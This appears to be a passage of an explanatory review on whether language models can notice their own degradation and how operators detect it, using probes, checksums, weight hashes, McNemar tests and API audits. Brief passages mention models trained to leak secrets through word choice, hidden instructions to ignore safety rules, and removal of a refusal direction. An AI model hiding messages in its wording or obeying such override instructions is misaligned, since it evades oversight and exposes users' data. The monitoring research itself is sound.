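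The failure at 8 bits is less surprising because most of the 8-bit models were barely impaired. On the MMLU-Pro exam, three of the four stayed within 0.2 points of the 16-bit score on average. Gemma was the exception, losing 18.8 points with AWQ. The 4-bit models are a better test of whether a model can notice impairment, but their losses were very uneven. Round-to-nearest cut Qwen3-32B's score from 69.1% to 25.8%, while GPTQ and AWQ lowered it by one to three points. The main results average over these methods, so they can't show whether the most damaged versions were any better at noticing their impairment.

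### A trace in the network but not in the text

A model might fail these questions because quantization leaves no trace, or because the model can't put the trace into words. To find out which, Izawa and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that score each possible label with its own weighted sum of the network's internal numbers.

The researchers used one probe to identify which version of a model had written a text. The 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions answered the same 3,000 questions. The researchers then fed the answers to the 16-bit model and gave the probe that model's internal signals. Accuracy was just under 40%, compared with 33% for guessing. For Gemma, the probe correctly identified 47.6% of the 4-bit answers, 36.7% of the 16-bit answers and 29.8% of the 8-bit answers.

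A second probe was used to distinguish the three versions by their own internal signals as they processed identical questions. Its accuracy was at chance at the embedding stage, which quantization had not changed. Accuracy rose to almost 100% after the first quantized layer and stayed above 80% to the end of the network. The direction of the signals was enough for this accuracy, while their size alone gave at most about 60%.

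This contrast is the paper's main result. Rounding changes the weights permanently, so it probably shifts the signals in a consistent way that a probe trained on 6,300 labelled examples can learn to recognize. The text probably shows little sign of this because most of the shifts are too small to change which token ranks first.

The probe also recognized 8-bit versions that had lost no measurable ability, so it was detecting a change, whether or not the change did harm. Its success therefore doesn't mean that the network holds a record of being impaired. Even an untrained network can carry traces of a change. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the signals for one of nine sentences in a network with 32 billion random weights. A probe picked out the disturbed sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

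### What training adds

Izawa and colleagues next fine-tuned the 16-bit models to recognize quantized text. They tested them on stories, code and mathematics, which were not in the training data:

| Task | Chance | Accuracy after training, four models |
|---|---|---|
| Name the bit-width behind a single text | 33% | 35% to 39% |
| Pick the text with a given bit-width from two | 50% | 58% to 64% |
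| Pick the text with a given bit-width from three | 33% | 61% to 63% |

With three texts to compare, the models identified the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time but did no better than chance (50%) at telling the other two apart. Those rates alone give an average of about 62%, which matches the last row.

Oddly, three texts were easier than two. If the three possible pairings were equally common and the models guessed between 8-bit and 16-bit texts, they found the 4-bit text in only about 62% to 71% of the pairs that had one. Three texts may be easier because the 8-bit and 16-bit versions often write nearly the same thing, so a model could pick out the 4-bit text as the different one without noticing that it was any worse. The researchers had dropped questions where all three texts were identical, but not those where only two matched. In any case, someone with a single damaged model has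 nothing to compare its text with, and training barely helped with single texts.

Training the models to read their own internal signals worked much better at first. The researchers trained one LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, and attached it to all three versions of a model. The prompts were identical, so the adapter could identify the bit-width only from internal signals. Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and reached 100%, even on wordings not in the training data. With three identical 16-bit copies, accuracy stayed at chance, which confirms that the adapter had been using internal differences between the versions.

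The skill did not carry over to other kinds of quantization. The training had used GPTQ with groups of 128 weights sharing a scale. When the researchers attached the adapter to 8-bit models made with AWQ or round-to-nearest, the models always answered "16-bit". Accuracy dropped steeply even on GPTQ models with groups of 64 or 256 weights, and training on GPTQ and AWQ together didn't solve the problem.

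Izawa and colleagues conclude that the adapter had learned to recognise the signs of particular methods. Their benchmark scores support this. The adapter correctly labelled 8-bit GPTQ models that had lost almost no ability, so it can't have been detecting lost ability. 4-bit Llama lost between 3.2 and 4.8 points on MMLU-Pro with all three group sizes, so a detector of impairment should have treated the three versions much alike. The adapter also made the 16-bit models more likely to call themselves abnormal or quantized. A model could therefore learn to name its bit-width without learning how that bit-width affects its abilities.

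The labels in this training were bit-widths, though, and nobody trained a model to report how much ability it had lost. Izawa and colleagues suggest teaching a model what its unquantized state looks like so that it could report any departure from that state, but they have not tested this.

### When models do notice a disturbance

Experiments on introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal states, have had more success with temporary changes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted concepts into the running total of Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. To isolate a concept such as dust, he recorded the model's signals for "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the difference to the running total while the model answered a prompt that explained the procedure and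 asked whether it detected an injected thought.

Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best setting. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, because otherwise it could have worked out the answer from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

Damage doesn't carry a meaning the way an injected concept such as "dust" does, so Lindsey's tests with random vectors are more relevant here. The random vectors had to be larger to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials. The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey inserted concepts and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injection. A user who suspects damage would probably ask something similar.

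Models did better in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers disturbed a model's internal signals for one of two sentences, either by setting random entries to zero and enlarging the rest or by adding random noise. Once the disturbance was strong enough, all eight models, with 8 to 36 billion weights, identified the disturbed sentence at least 80% of the time, and most reached 100%.

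With only one sentence to judge, no model reported a disturbance more than 12.6% of the time when there was none. Under the strongest disturbances that still left the models able to answer simple questions, five of the eight models reported noise at least 95.9% of the time and zeroed entries at least 66% of the time, while the other three did less well. The disturbances did not make the models answer yes to unrelated questions, such as whether the sentence was in French.

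These reports may reflect a general sense that something is odd. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition that used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without altering its internal signals. Four open-weight models often reported an injection even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. A general sense of oddness could still help detect damage, but it would produce many false positives if strange prompts also triggered it.

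Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that the models he tested could not report changes to their computation. He altered one internal component at a time in eight models with up to 15 billion weights and asked each model whether its computation had changed. Their answers separated real changes from sham ones with an AUC of 0.5007, which is chance. Linear probes on two of the models detected the changes with accuracies of 75% and 95.8%, so the information was present in those models, as it was in the quantized models. Fornasiere and colleagues usually disturbed every layer and used several larger models, which may explain why their results were much better.

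Training can also teach a model to answer "no" out of habit. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found signs of detection in the middle layers of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. These signs faded in the last layers, and the model then denied any injection. Giving it a document that argued for AI introspection raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms.

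*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced a similar default in Gemma 3 27B to some late components that promote the answer "No". Earlier components that respond to an injection can suppress them. Removing the internal direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Izawa and colleagues did not try either technique, so trained denial could partly explain why their models failed to report quantization.

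### Why permanent damage may be harder to notice

Most of these experiments left part of the prompt undisturbed. Fornasiere and colleagues altered one sentence, and Lindsey began his injection partway through the prompt. The attention parts of the network could therefore compare disturbed signals with normal ones. Quantization affects every token, so the prompt provides no normal signals for comparison. To make the comparison, the model would need a record of its normal state in its weights, and there is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce one.

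Permanent damage can also alter the components that would have to detect it, whereas a brief disturbance leaves the weights intact. The disturbances in these experiments were also often large. Rubin and colleagues used vectors four times as long as a typical signal, while 8-bit rounding is slight enough to leave most exam scores unchanged. Detection also depended on the layer. When they disturbed one sentence after the first layer of a trained model, it identified the sentence correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with only 37.7% when they did so six layers later.

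None of these studies separates the three explanations. One way to test the first would be to process half of a prompt with 16-bit weights and half with 4-bit weights, then ask the model which half was different. If models could answer correctly but still failed to report quantization when the whole prompt was processed with 4-bit weights, the likely reason would be that they had nothing to compare it with.

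By this reasoning, a model should be more likely to notice a brief hardware fault or a flipped bit in the key-value cache than damage to its weights. But such a fault may begin with a single wrong number, a much smaller disturbance than the noise Fornasiere and colleagues added to whole sentences.

Training models to detect temporary disturbances has limits like those of the adapter. The models in *Steering Awareness* (2025) learned to detect up to 95.5% of injected concepts that were not in their training, with no false alarms. Their success with other types of vector depended closely on how similar those vectors were to the direction used in training. The trained models were also easier to sway with injected vectors, so detecting a disturbance did not help them resist it.

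Permanent damage is easier to find from outside the damaged model. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of Qwen3.5-27B with strong noise, after which the copy could solve almost nothing. They told the intact model that some values in the copy were corrupt and let it inspect the weights with software and run tests. It found the damaged matrix and wrote new values that restored 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks. The intact model made the diagnosis after being told there was a fault, although the researchers describe this as a model repairing itself.

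### How far does the comparison with anosognosia go?

The French neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word anosognosia in 1914 to describe two stroke patients who seemed unaware that their left side was paralysed. According to *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, patients with severe forms do not accept that they are paralysed even when a doctor asks them to clap, and some insist they have just clapped. The condition occurs in 10% to 18% of people with weakness on one side soon after a stroke, according to *The neurological implications of metacognition*.

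*Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* notes that some patients deny their paralysis in words while their actions show that they know of it. This is the closest parallel to the quantized models, since in both cases information is present that does not reach the verbal report. But the patients' actions use that information, while the probes show only that an outside classifier can read it.

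The causes probably differ as well. One theory is that anosognosia results from a failure of the brain's system for comparing intended movements with actual ones, which would mean the patient has lost a monitor that once worked. Izawa and colleagues think language models never developed such a monitor, which fits the poor answers of their 16-bit models. A patient with a paralysed arm also has an obvious disability, unlike most of the 8-bit models.

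Watching a video of themselves has helped some patients recognize their paralysis. Izawa and colleagues had this in mind when they showed the models their own answers. The video shows an arm that doesn't move, but a quantized model's answer usually contains no comparable sign of damage.

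## Which automatic checks detect a degraded model?

Operators can check a model's arithmetic, stored weights, text or answers instead of relying on its self-reports about its condition. These checks require different amounts of resources and detect different kinds of damage, and only some show whether the model has become worse. For example, a classifier trained on a model's internal signals can recognize quantized versions even when they have lost no measurable ability.

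### Alarms for extreme numbers

The check that takes the least compute looks for NaN or infinity among the numbers a network computes, but it misses a lot on its own. In Tung and colleagues' simulation of permanent chip defects, only about 1% of the corrupted values were NaN or infinity, although an enormous value can still overflow to infinity a few operations later.

Even an infinite value can go unnoticed during training. When the gradient's size G exceeds a limit τ, training software usually multiplies the gradient by τ/G to reduce it. When G is infinite, that factor is zero, so the model learns nothing from that batch of text and no error message appears.

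Altenbernd and colleagues therefore raise an alarm whenever the gradient's size is infinite or NaN. They also raise one when the size of the weight updates changes suddenly:

ΔR > μ / (α × √ΔG)

Here ΔR is the change in update size since the previous step, μ is the average such change early in training, ΔG is the rise in gradient size, and α sets the sensitivity. With the paper's α of 0.05, if the gradient size rises by 4, the update size must change by ten times μ to trigger the alarm. If the gradient size rises by 400, a change of μ is enough.

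When the alarm goes off, the software repeats the training step. Altenbernd and colleagues tested this on models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights, injecting a fault about once every 100 steps. The smallest model finished with a loss of 3.50 in a clean run and 3.61 with uncorrected faults. With the alarm and repeated steps, its loss was 3.50, and the two larger models also recovered. The alarm slowed training by about 1% and never went off in clean runs.

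The test favoured the method in two ways. The researchers injected faults where they knew the effects would be large, and they switched the fault off while the software repeated the step. A permanent defect could also spoil the second attempt.

### Checking the arithmetic

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying tables of inputs by tables of weights. Engineers can check these products with algorithm-based fault tolerance, which relies on the fact that adding up the inputs and then multiplying gives the same total as multiplying first and then adding up the outputs.

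Suppose two tokens have the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a column of weights is (5, −6). The outputs are −7 and −9, which add up to −16. Adding the inputs first gives (4, 6), and multiplying that by the weights also gives −16. If a fault flips one mantissa bit and turns −9 into −11, the outputs add up to −18 and the totals no longer match. The totals rarely match exactly even without a fault, because the chip rounds its results. The software therefore has to allow a small difference, and it misses faults that change the total by less than that.

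A range check is cheaper. Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, use a mathematical limit on the size of each output:

|x·y| ≤ ‖x‖ × ‖y‖

For the inputs (3, 4) and the weights (5, −6), the limit is 5 × 7.8, or about 39. An output of −11 is within the limit, so this check misses the fault that the checksum detected. But if the fault flips the second exponent bit, −9 becomes about −1.7 × 10^20, and both checks detect it.

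The researchers compared the two methods on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, flipping bits in 1 to 256 outputs at a time. On average, the range check detected 99% as many faults as the checksum, which itself missed some. The range check slowed the models by less than 5%, and the larger ones hardly at all, while the checksum slowed them by 6% to 13%. Those figures leave out the time needed to calculate the limits, which was also shorter for the range check. Neither method raised any false alarms.

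The range check did much worse on the router of a mixture-of-experts model, the part that decides which experts process each token. It was only 55% as effective as the checksum there. A small error can change which expert has the highest score without making any score unusually large.

Both methods missed some small faults that still changed the text. Some of these spread through the key-value cache, where later steps reuse a corrupted value that neither method checks again. The study counted changed outputs, not wrong ones, so its results don't show how many fluent errors the checks would prevent. Such evidence is scarce for language models in general. *RangeGuard*, a 2026 paper on correcting errors in stored numbers, notes that most research on how hardware errors affect complete neural networks has used image classifiers.

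### Cheaper checksums and their limits

Checksums add less computation if engineers use them only where faults do the most harm. Huang and colleagues protected the steps that shorten a list of numbers or keep it the same length, but not those that expand it. This covered about 31% of the matrix arithmetic and prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss that faults would otherwise have caused. They estimated the added computation by counting operations, so the actual delay could be different.

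Engineers can also build the checks into the chip. The design in *ReaLM* (2025) starts a correction only when errors are large or frequent enough to matter. With it, faults raised perplexity by 0.29 instead of 18.54, and it added 1.42% to the circuit's area and 1.79% to its power use. The design covers only temporary faults in arithmetic, on the grounds that permanent ones are fairly easy to detect. Permanent faults may be harder to detect than that, since standard stress tests missed most of Zheng and colleagues' defective GPUs at ByteDance.

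Checksums on products can't detect a weight that was already wrong when the multiplication began. If a memory fault changes −6 to −4 in the example above, the outputs become −3 and −1, which add up to −4. Multiplying (4, 6) by the corrupted weights also gives −4, so the check passes because the arithmetic is correct, even though the model is using the wrong weight.

Checksums also mostly failed when Ma and colleagues tried them on real faulty machines that a cloud company had withdrawn. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, this suggests that the faults lay outside the circuits that multiply matrices. Checksums are hard to extend to other operations, because many of those operations have no simple property like the matching totals.

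Another check is to run the same computation twice. Huang and colleagues had the model generate the first token of its answer a second time and start again if the two tokens differed. This detected 82% of the harmful faults in the early stages of an answer and delayed the first token by 3.4%. It missed some faults that corrupted the cache, because both attempts read the same corrupted values. For the same reason, it can't detect pruning or a damaged weight. It also requires a model that always picks the most likely token, since random sampling could make the two tokens differ without any fault.

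### Checking the stored weights

A corrupted weight is easy to detect if the operator has stored a hash of the original weights file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if even one bit of the file changes. Recalculating the hash shows whether the weights in memory have changed. It doesn't show whether a change matters, and it can't detect errors in the arithmetic, the cache or the software that runs the model.

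*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) uses hashes to find the exact flipped bit. Reading every weight of a large model can be slow, so the method first runs the damaged model and a clean copy on the same text and compares the running totals after each layer. The first layer where the totals differ by more than normal rounding is the likely site of the fault. The method then hashes the weight matrices in the affected part of that layer and compares individual weights only where the hashes differ. For a 16-layer model, this reduces the number of comparisons from about 1.88 billion to 17 million. Replacing the corrupted matrix with the clean one restored the model's accuracy in every test.

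They also have a method for operators without a clean copy. It multiplies one layer's contribution to the running total by various factors a between 0.6 and 1.4, and adds up how much the model's loss changes:

sensitivity = Σₐ |loss(a) − loss(1)|

Amplifying or weakening a healthy layer makes little difference to the model. Amplifying a corrupted layer makes the model much worse, and weakening it makes the model better, so the corrupted layer has unusually high sensitivity. The method found the right layer in all eight single-fault tests, four each on versions of Llama with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. Removing that layer's contribution raised the smaller model's score on the MMLU exam from 3.2% to 51%, compared with 61% before the fault.

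These faults were easy to notice because the researchers had chosen bits that would do severe damage. The model's score of 3.2% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had presumably stopped giving usable answers. It is unknown whether the method could find a fault that lowers the score by two or three points. The method doesn't need a clean copy of the model, but it does need the right answer to each exam question, because its loss is based on the probability the model assigns to that answer.

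A simpler check, LM-Fix, runs a fixed input through the model and compares the numbers from the last layer with a stored result. Karamat and colleagues say that it misses bit flips that have little effect and that one input may not exercise every part of the network.

### Signals that need no right answers

Hashes and checksums detect changes in a computation. An operator usually wants to know something else: how much ability the model has lost. Wang and Bagci tested whether three measurements could reveal this without any questions whose answers are known. The first was the rise in broken templates when models had to write an answer twice. The second was how much less probable a fixed passage of text had become, which is the same information as a rise in perplexity. The third was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the intact model, a measure of how differently two models distribute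 their probability:

KL = Σᵢ p(i) × log( p(i) / q(i) )

Here p(i) and q(i) are the probabilities that the two models give to token i. If the intact model gives Canberra 73% and Sydney 27%, and the damaged one gives them 38% and 62%, the divergence is about 0.25. The divergence doesn't depend on which answer is right, so it would be the same if the cities were swapped and the change had corrected the model's preference.

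Wang and Bagci took seven of their eight models and fitted a curve that converted each signal into a loss of accuracy. They then used the curve to predict the losses of the eighth model, and repeated this with each model left out in turn. The predictions covered 547 combinations of model and damage in which the model had lost at most half its ability. They measured success with R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

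An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average loss, and a negative value means they are worse.

| Signal | R² | Squared error, compared with always predicting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Broken templates | 0.38 | 62% as large |
| Perplexity of a fixed passage | −0.88 | 188% as large |
| Divergence from the intact model | −0.15 | 115% as large |

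Wang and Bagci had predicted that broken templates would reach at least 0.5 and beat the other two signals by at least 0.1. Broken templates beat the other signals by that margin but did not reach 0.5, so the test failed.

A signal can be useful even when its R² is negative. Suppose three versions of a model have lost 10%, 20% and 30% of their ability, but the signal rises twice as fast in this model as in the ones used to fit the curve. The curve then predicts losses of 20%, 40% and 60%, which puts the versions in the right order but gives an R² of −6. An operator who had measured this model before could fit a better curve.

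The test required estimating the size of the loss in an unfamiliar model. Most operators have an easier task, because they usually have one known model and want to notice when it changes. Wang and Bagci checked for such changes themselves when they rebuilt damaged models for later experiments. They confirmed that each model was the same as before by checking that its log-probability for a fixed passage matched the stored value to within 0.1%.

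They conclude that detecting degradation requires either labelled checks or human oversight. Their test doesn't fully support this, because it included only damaged models and so couldn't measure how often a signal would raise a false alarm or miss a fault. It does support the narrower conclusion that people shouldn't use a curve from other models to estimate a loss of accuracy from a rise in perplexity.

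### Comparing answers question by question

A labelled check measures lost accuracy directly, but its result depends partly on chance. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) found that rerunning Llama 3.1 8B with nothing changed flipped 1.3% of its results between right and wrong. Changing the software, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU flipped 2.4% to 2.8%. None of these changes made the model significantly worse.

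To separate real losses from this noise, the researchers adapted a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores every question on which the two versions had the same result. If b answers went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, McNemar's statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions before and after an update. Its score falls from 80% to 77% because 60 right answers became wrong and 30 wrong answers became right. McNemar's test statistic is (60 − 30)²/(60 + 30), or 10. If the update had not changed the model's underlying accuracy, a difference at least this large would occur about twice in 1,000 tests (p ≈ 0.002).

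A test that compares only the totals, 800 and 770 right answers, treats them as if they came from two separate sets of questions. It gives p ≈ 0.10, which most researchers would not count as evidence of a change. The test allows for the possibility that one version got easier questions, even though both versions answered the same ones.

Kübler and colleagues use an exact version of the test that detects only losses. It computes the probability that a fair coin would land heads at least 60 times in 90 tosses, which is about 1 in 1,000.

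They applied it to compressed versions of several models on up to 25,282 questions. One version of Llama 3.1 8B, which used 8-bit numbers for the cache and the attention calculations, lost only 0.79 percentage points of accuracy. The test gave p ≈ 0.00002, so the loss was almost certainly real. Another 8-bit version changed nearly as many results (8.7%, compared with 9.0%) but lost no accuracy, so counting changed results alone would have made the two look about equally bad.

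The evidence for smaller losses is weaker. A version of Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.29 points, with p ≈ 0.025. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of three related tests falls below 0.05, which could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%. That rule flags even a version of Llama 3.1 8B that lost only 0.11 points, although the test on all the questions together gave p ≈ 0.21.

The most dramatic drop was in a 4-bit version of the 70B model, whose score fell from 57% to 18%. The loss was much smaller when the same weights ran in different software, which pointed to a bug in vLLM, the program originally used to run the model. A hash of the weights would not have detected such a bug.

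The drawback of labelled checks is the number of questions they require. Kübler and colleagues' formula for the power of their test implies that, for a 95% chance of detecting a loss and a 5% risk of a false alarm,

questions needed ≈ 10.8 × f / d²

where f is the share of results that flip and d is the fall in accuracy. If 9% of results flip, detecting a fall of three points takes about 1,100 questions, and detecting a fall of one point takes about 9,700.

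Operators can shorten the test by dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues had the intact model answer the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro ten times with some randomness. It was right every time or wrong every time on 5,604 of them. The remaining questions contained 86% to 89% of the flips in two compressed versions of the model. This agrees with Yamamoto and Matsuura's finding that faults mostly harm answers that were already unreliable.

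### Checking a model from outside

Many people use models through an API, a connection to a model that runs on a provider's computers. They can't inspect its weights or arithmetic, and a provider could save money by quietly substituting a quantized version. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a check for customers who have their own copy of the model the provider claims to run.

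The customer sends 100 ordinary prompts to the API, collects one response to each, and then generates 100 responses to each prompt with the local copy. Every response gets a score, which is the average logarithm of the ranks the local copy assigns to its tokens among the candidates at each position. Less likely tokens raise the score. A short response whose tokens rank first, first and third scores (0 + 0 + 1.10)/3, or about 0.37.

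If the API's response scores higher than 37 of the 100 local ones, its percentile is 0.37. When the two models are identical, the 100 percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the API runs a version that picks unlikely tokens more often, too many percentiles will be close to 1. A standard statistical test then shows whether the spread is uneven enough to be suspicious.

A provider might send only some requests to the substitute, so Zhu and colleagues varied that share from none to all and averaged the rate of detection:

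| Model | 4-bit version | 8-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.39 | 0.05 |

The researchers set the false alarm rate at 5%, so a test that guessed at random would also score about 0.05. The method was therefore no better than chance on the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma. Two other methods tried on these versions also failed. Hidden instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules were much easier to detect, with scores of 0.86 to 0.90.

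Failing to detect an 8-bit version may do little harm, since most of the 8-bit models that Izawa and colleagues tested had lost almost no accuracy. But the test measures how much responses differ, not whether they are worse, and a real loss could be just as hard to detect if it affected only a few facts. The 100 everyday prompts are unlikely to cover many obscure subjects, and the responses were at most 30 tokens long.

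A check can also flag a harmless difference. When Zhu and colleagues tested commercial providers, a method that compares responses character by character flagged one provider's version of Mistral every time, because each response was missing a space at the start. When the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. Their own method had flagged the same version 19% of the time. It flagged the Llama model from two other providers in 96% and 99% of trials, which shows that those versions behaved differently but not that they were worse.

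The method works only for models whose weights are public. A customer of a closed model could instead store its answers to a set of questions and ask the same questions again later. McNemar's test needs only a list of right and wrong results, so it would work here too, although it couldn't distinguish a fault from a deliberate update by the provider.

### What a workable combination needs

No single check detects every kind of damage. The table lists what each check should detect, based on how it works, and the limits above still apply.

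| Damage | Range check or product checksum | Hash of the weights | Labelled check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief arithmetic fault | Yes, if the error is large enough | No | Only if it happens during the test |
| Small change to a stored weight | Usually not | Yes | Only if enough answers change |
| Pruning or quantization | No | Yes, even if harmless | Yes, with enough questions |
| Bug in the software that runs the model | Usually not | No | Yes, if it affects the test |

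Only the labelled check shows that a model's answers have become worse. To use it, an operator needs the intact model's stored result on every question, not just its total score, and a few repeated runs to measure how many results change by chance. A weekly test with a 5% risk of a false alarm will raise two or three false alarms a year, so an operator should repeat a failed test on new questions before replacing any hardware.

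The known answers don't have to cover everything that the model can do. The four tasks from which Wang and Bagci predicted the losses on the other twelve were two tests of common sense, one of elementary science and one of copying a nonsense word. These four gave them the strength h of the damage. If task j has fragility nⱼ and keeps a share cⱼ of its ability above chance, then

h = Σⱼ nⱼ × (−log cⱼ) / Σⱼ nⱼ²

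If a sturdy task with a fragility of 0.5 keeps 90% of its ability and a delicate one with a fragility of 2 keeps 67%, then h is about 0.2, and a task with a fragility of 1 should keep e^(−0.2), or about 82%. Using fragilities from other families of models made the predictions only slightly less accurate. The predictions can reveal a serious loss but not a small one, and an operator whose customers need long calculations or programs has to test those directly.

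The questions should also include rare facts, because an ordinary exam can hide their loss. Suppose rare facts make up 5% of an exam, and damage changes 22% of the answers on them from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right by luck. On the other questions, 2% of the answers change, half in each direction. The total score falls by one percentage point, and by the formula above an operator would need about 3,350 questions to detect the drop. With only rare-fact questions, about 65 would be enough.

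How often an answer appears on the web is only a rough guide for choosing those questions. Wang and Bagci found a better one by damaging models at random and recording which facts disappeared first. How well a fact survived random damage predicted how well it would survive pruning or quantization, with median correlations of 0.58 to 0.71, compared with 0.23 to 0.37 for the frequency of the answer. An operator with access to the weights could damage a spare copy in the same way, then build the test from the correct answers that disappear first.

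## Do people notice when a model has been degraded?

Few users test a model on questions with known answers. They form an impression from reading what it writes. In blind comparisons, people prefer an intact model to a heavily compressed one, but only slightly. Users have noticed several faults in deployed models before the companies running them did. The evidence that people can spot an error in a single plausible answer is much weaker.

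### Blind comparisons

Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, ran the most direct test. They quantized Command R+, a model with 103 billion weights made by their employer, Cohere, and gave the 16-bit and quantized versions the same 150 difficult prompts in each of five languages. Native-level speakers saw each pair of answers in shuffled order and chose the better one. They did the same for 150 easier prompts. Converting the published results into the share of comparisons that the quantized version won, where 50% means no overall preference, gives:

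| Language | 8-bit, hard prompts | 4-bit, hard prompts | 4-bit, easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 46.3% | 41.7% | 45.3% |
| Spanish | 50.3% | 47.7% | 49.3% |
| Japanese | 53.7% | 42.0% | 51.3% |
| Korean | 44.0% | 47.7% | 46.0% |
| English | 48.0% | 46.3% | 45.0% |
| Average | 48.5% | 45.1% | 47.4% |

With 150 prompts, chance can move a result by about eight points either way, so the French and Japanese results for hard prompts at 4 bits only just stand out from chance. The averages are more reliable. The 4-bit version won 45.1% of 750 comparisons on hard prompts, which would be unlikely if the judges had no preference. The 8-bit average could easily be due to chance.

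Marchisio and colleagues describe the damage as much larger than this. In Japanese, they report a loss of 1.7% on automatic tests and 16.0% according to people, and they conclude that automatic tests severely underestimate the harm. But the second figure is the shortfall from an even split, as a fraction of 50%:

(42.0% − 50%) / 50% = −16%

This is a different scale from a test score, because judges could prefer the original every time, a loss of 100%, even if the only flaw in each quantized answer were one slightly clumsy phrase. GPT-4 also judged the same pairs. On hard prompts in the four languages other than English, the 4-bit version won 44.0% of comparisons according to GPT-4 and 44.8% according to people, so the human judges noticed little that GPT-4 missed.

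A single comparison is weak evidence of which answer came from the 4-bit model. Someone who always guessed that it was the worse answer would be right about 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a weak preference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 780 comparisons.

Public votes give a similar picture for 8-bit models. Visitors to LMArena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, and a model rated D points above another should win a share of

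1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In October 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) listed the 16-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B at 1337 and the 8-bit version at 1332, each with a margin of error of 6 points and more than 10,000 votes. A five-point lead means the 16-bit version would win 50.7% of the time, and the margins are wide enough that even this small difference may not be real.

The same was true of older translation networks. In *Pieces of Eight* (2018), native speakers scored 100 shuffled sentences for each of five systems, from 0 for unintelligible to 5 for perfect. The 8-bit versions scored within 0.11 points of the 32-bit versions, and three of the five scored higher. One 32-bit system wrote that people "had been at the party leadership since 1946", while its 8-bit version wrote that they were standing "at the top of the party". A reader might find the 8-bit wording awkward but would be unlikely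 to suspect that the network was damaged.

The closest test for pruning is a blind comparison by Chrysostomou and colleagues, in which people judged summaries written by models. The judges found more repetition and missing information in the pruned models' summaries, but less invented content. None of these tests included a model with a hardware fault, and none asked people whether the model that wrote an answer was damaged.

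Wahle's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, comes closer to that question, although its models were not damaged in the usual sense. They were trained to leak secrets through their choice of words, which ruled out many of the words they would normally use and led to oddities such as spelling errors. Annotators who knew they were looking for a tampered model were right 91% of the time with two texts side by side and 79% with one. With one text, they correctly identified 97% of the normal model's answers but only 61% of the tampered model's. The advantage of comparing two texts probably carries over to damaged models, since Izawa and colleagues found that trained models could recognize 4-bit text only by comparison. The success rates probably don't carry over, because the annotators were looking for odd wording, which a fluent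 error may not have.

### Faults that users noticed first

Three software faults intermittently degraded Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025, and users noticed before the company did. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The first fault began on 5 August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late that month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

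Some of the faults were harder to notice than others. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, which gave weaker answers, and nothing in the text showed that the requests had been misdirected. In the worst hour, it misdirected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one request misdirected.

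Another fault put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code, both of which were easy to notice. A third sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. The next most likely token usually fits the grammar of the sentence, so many of these substitutions were probably hard to spot.

Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A user who reads the whole answer sees these mistakes, but an evaluation that scores only the final result misses them. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems went unnoticed internally for too long. Anthropic also took time to identify which models were affected. Its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it added the older Opus 3 to the list on 12 September,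 more than five weeks after the first fault began.

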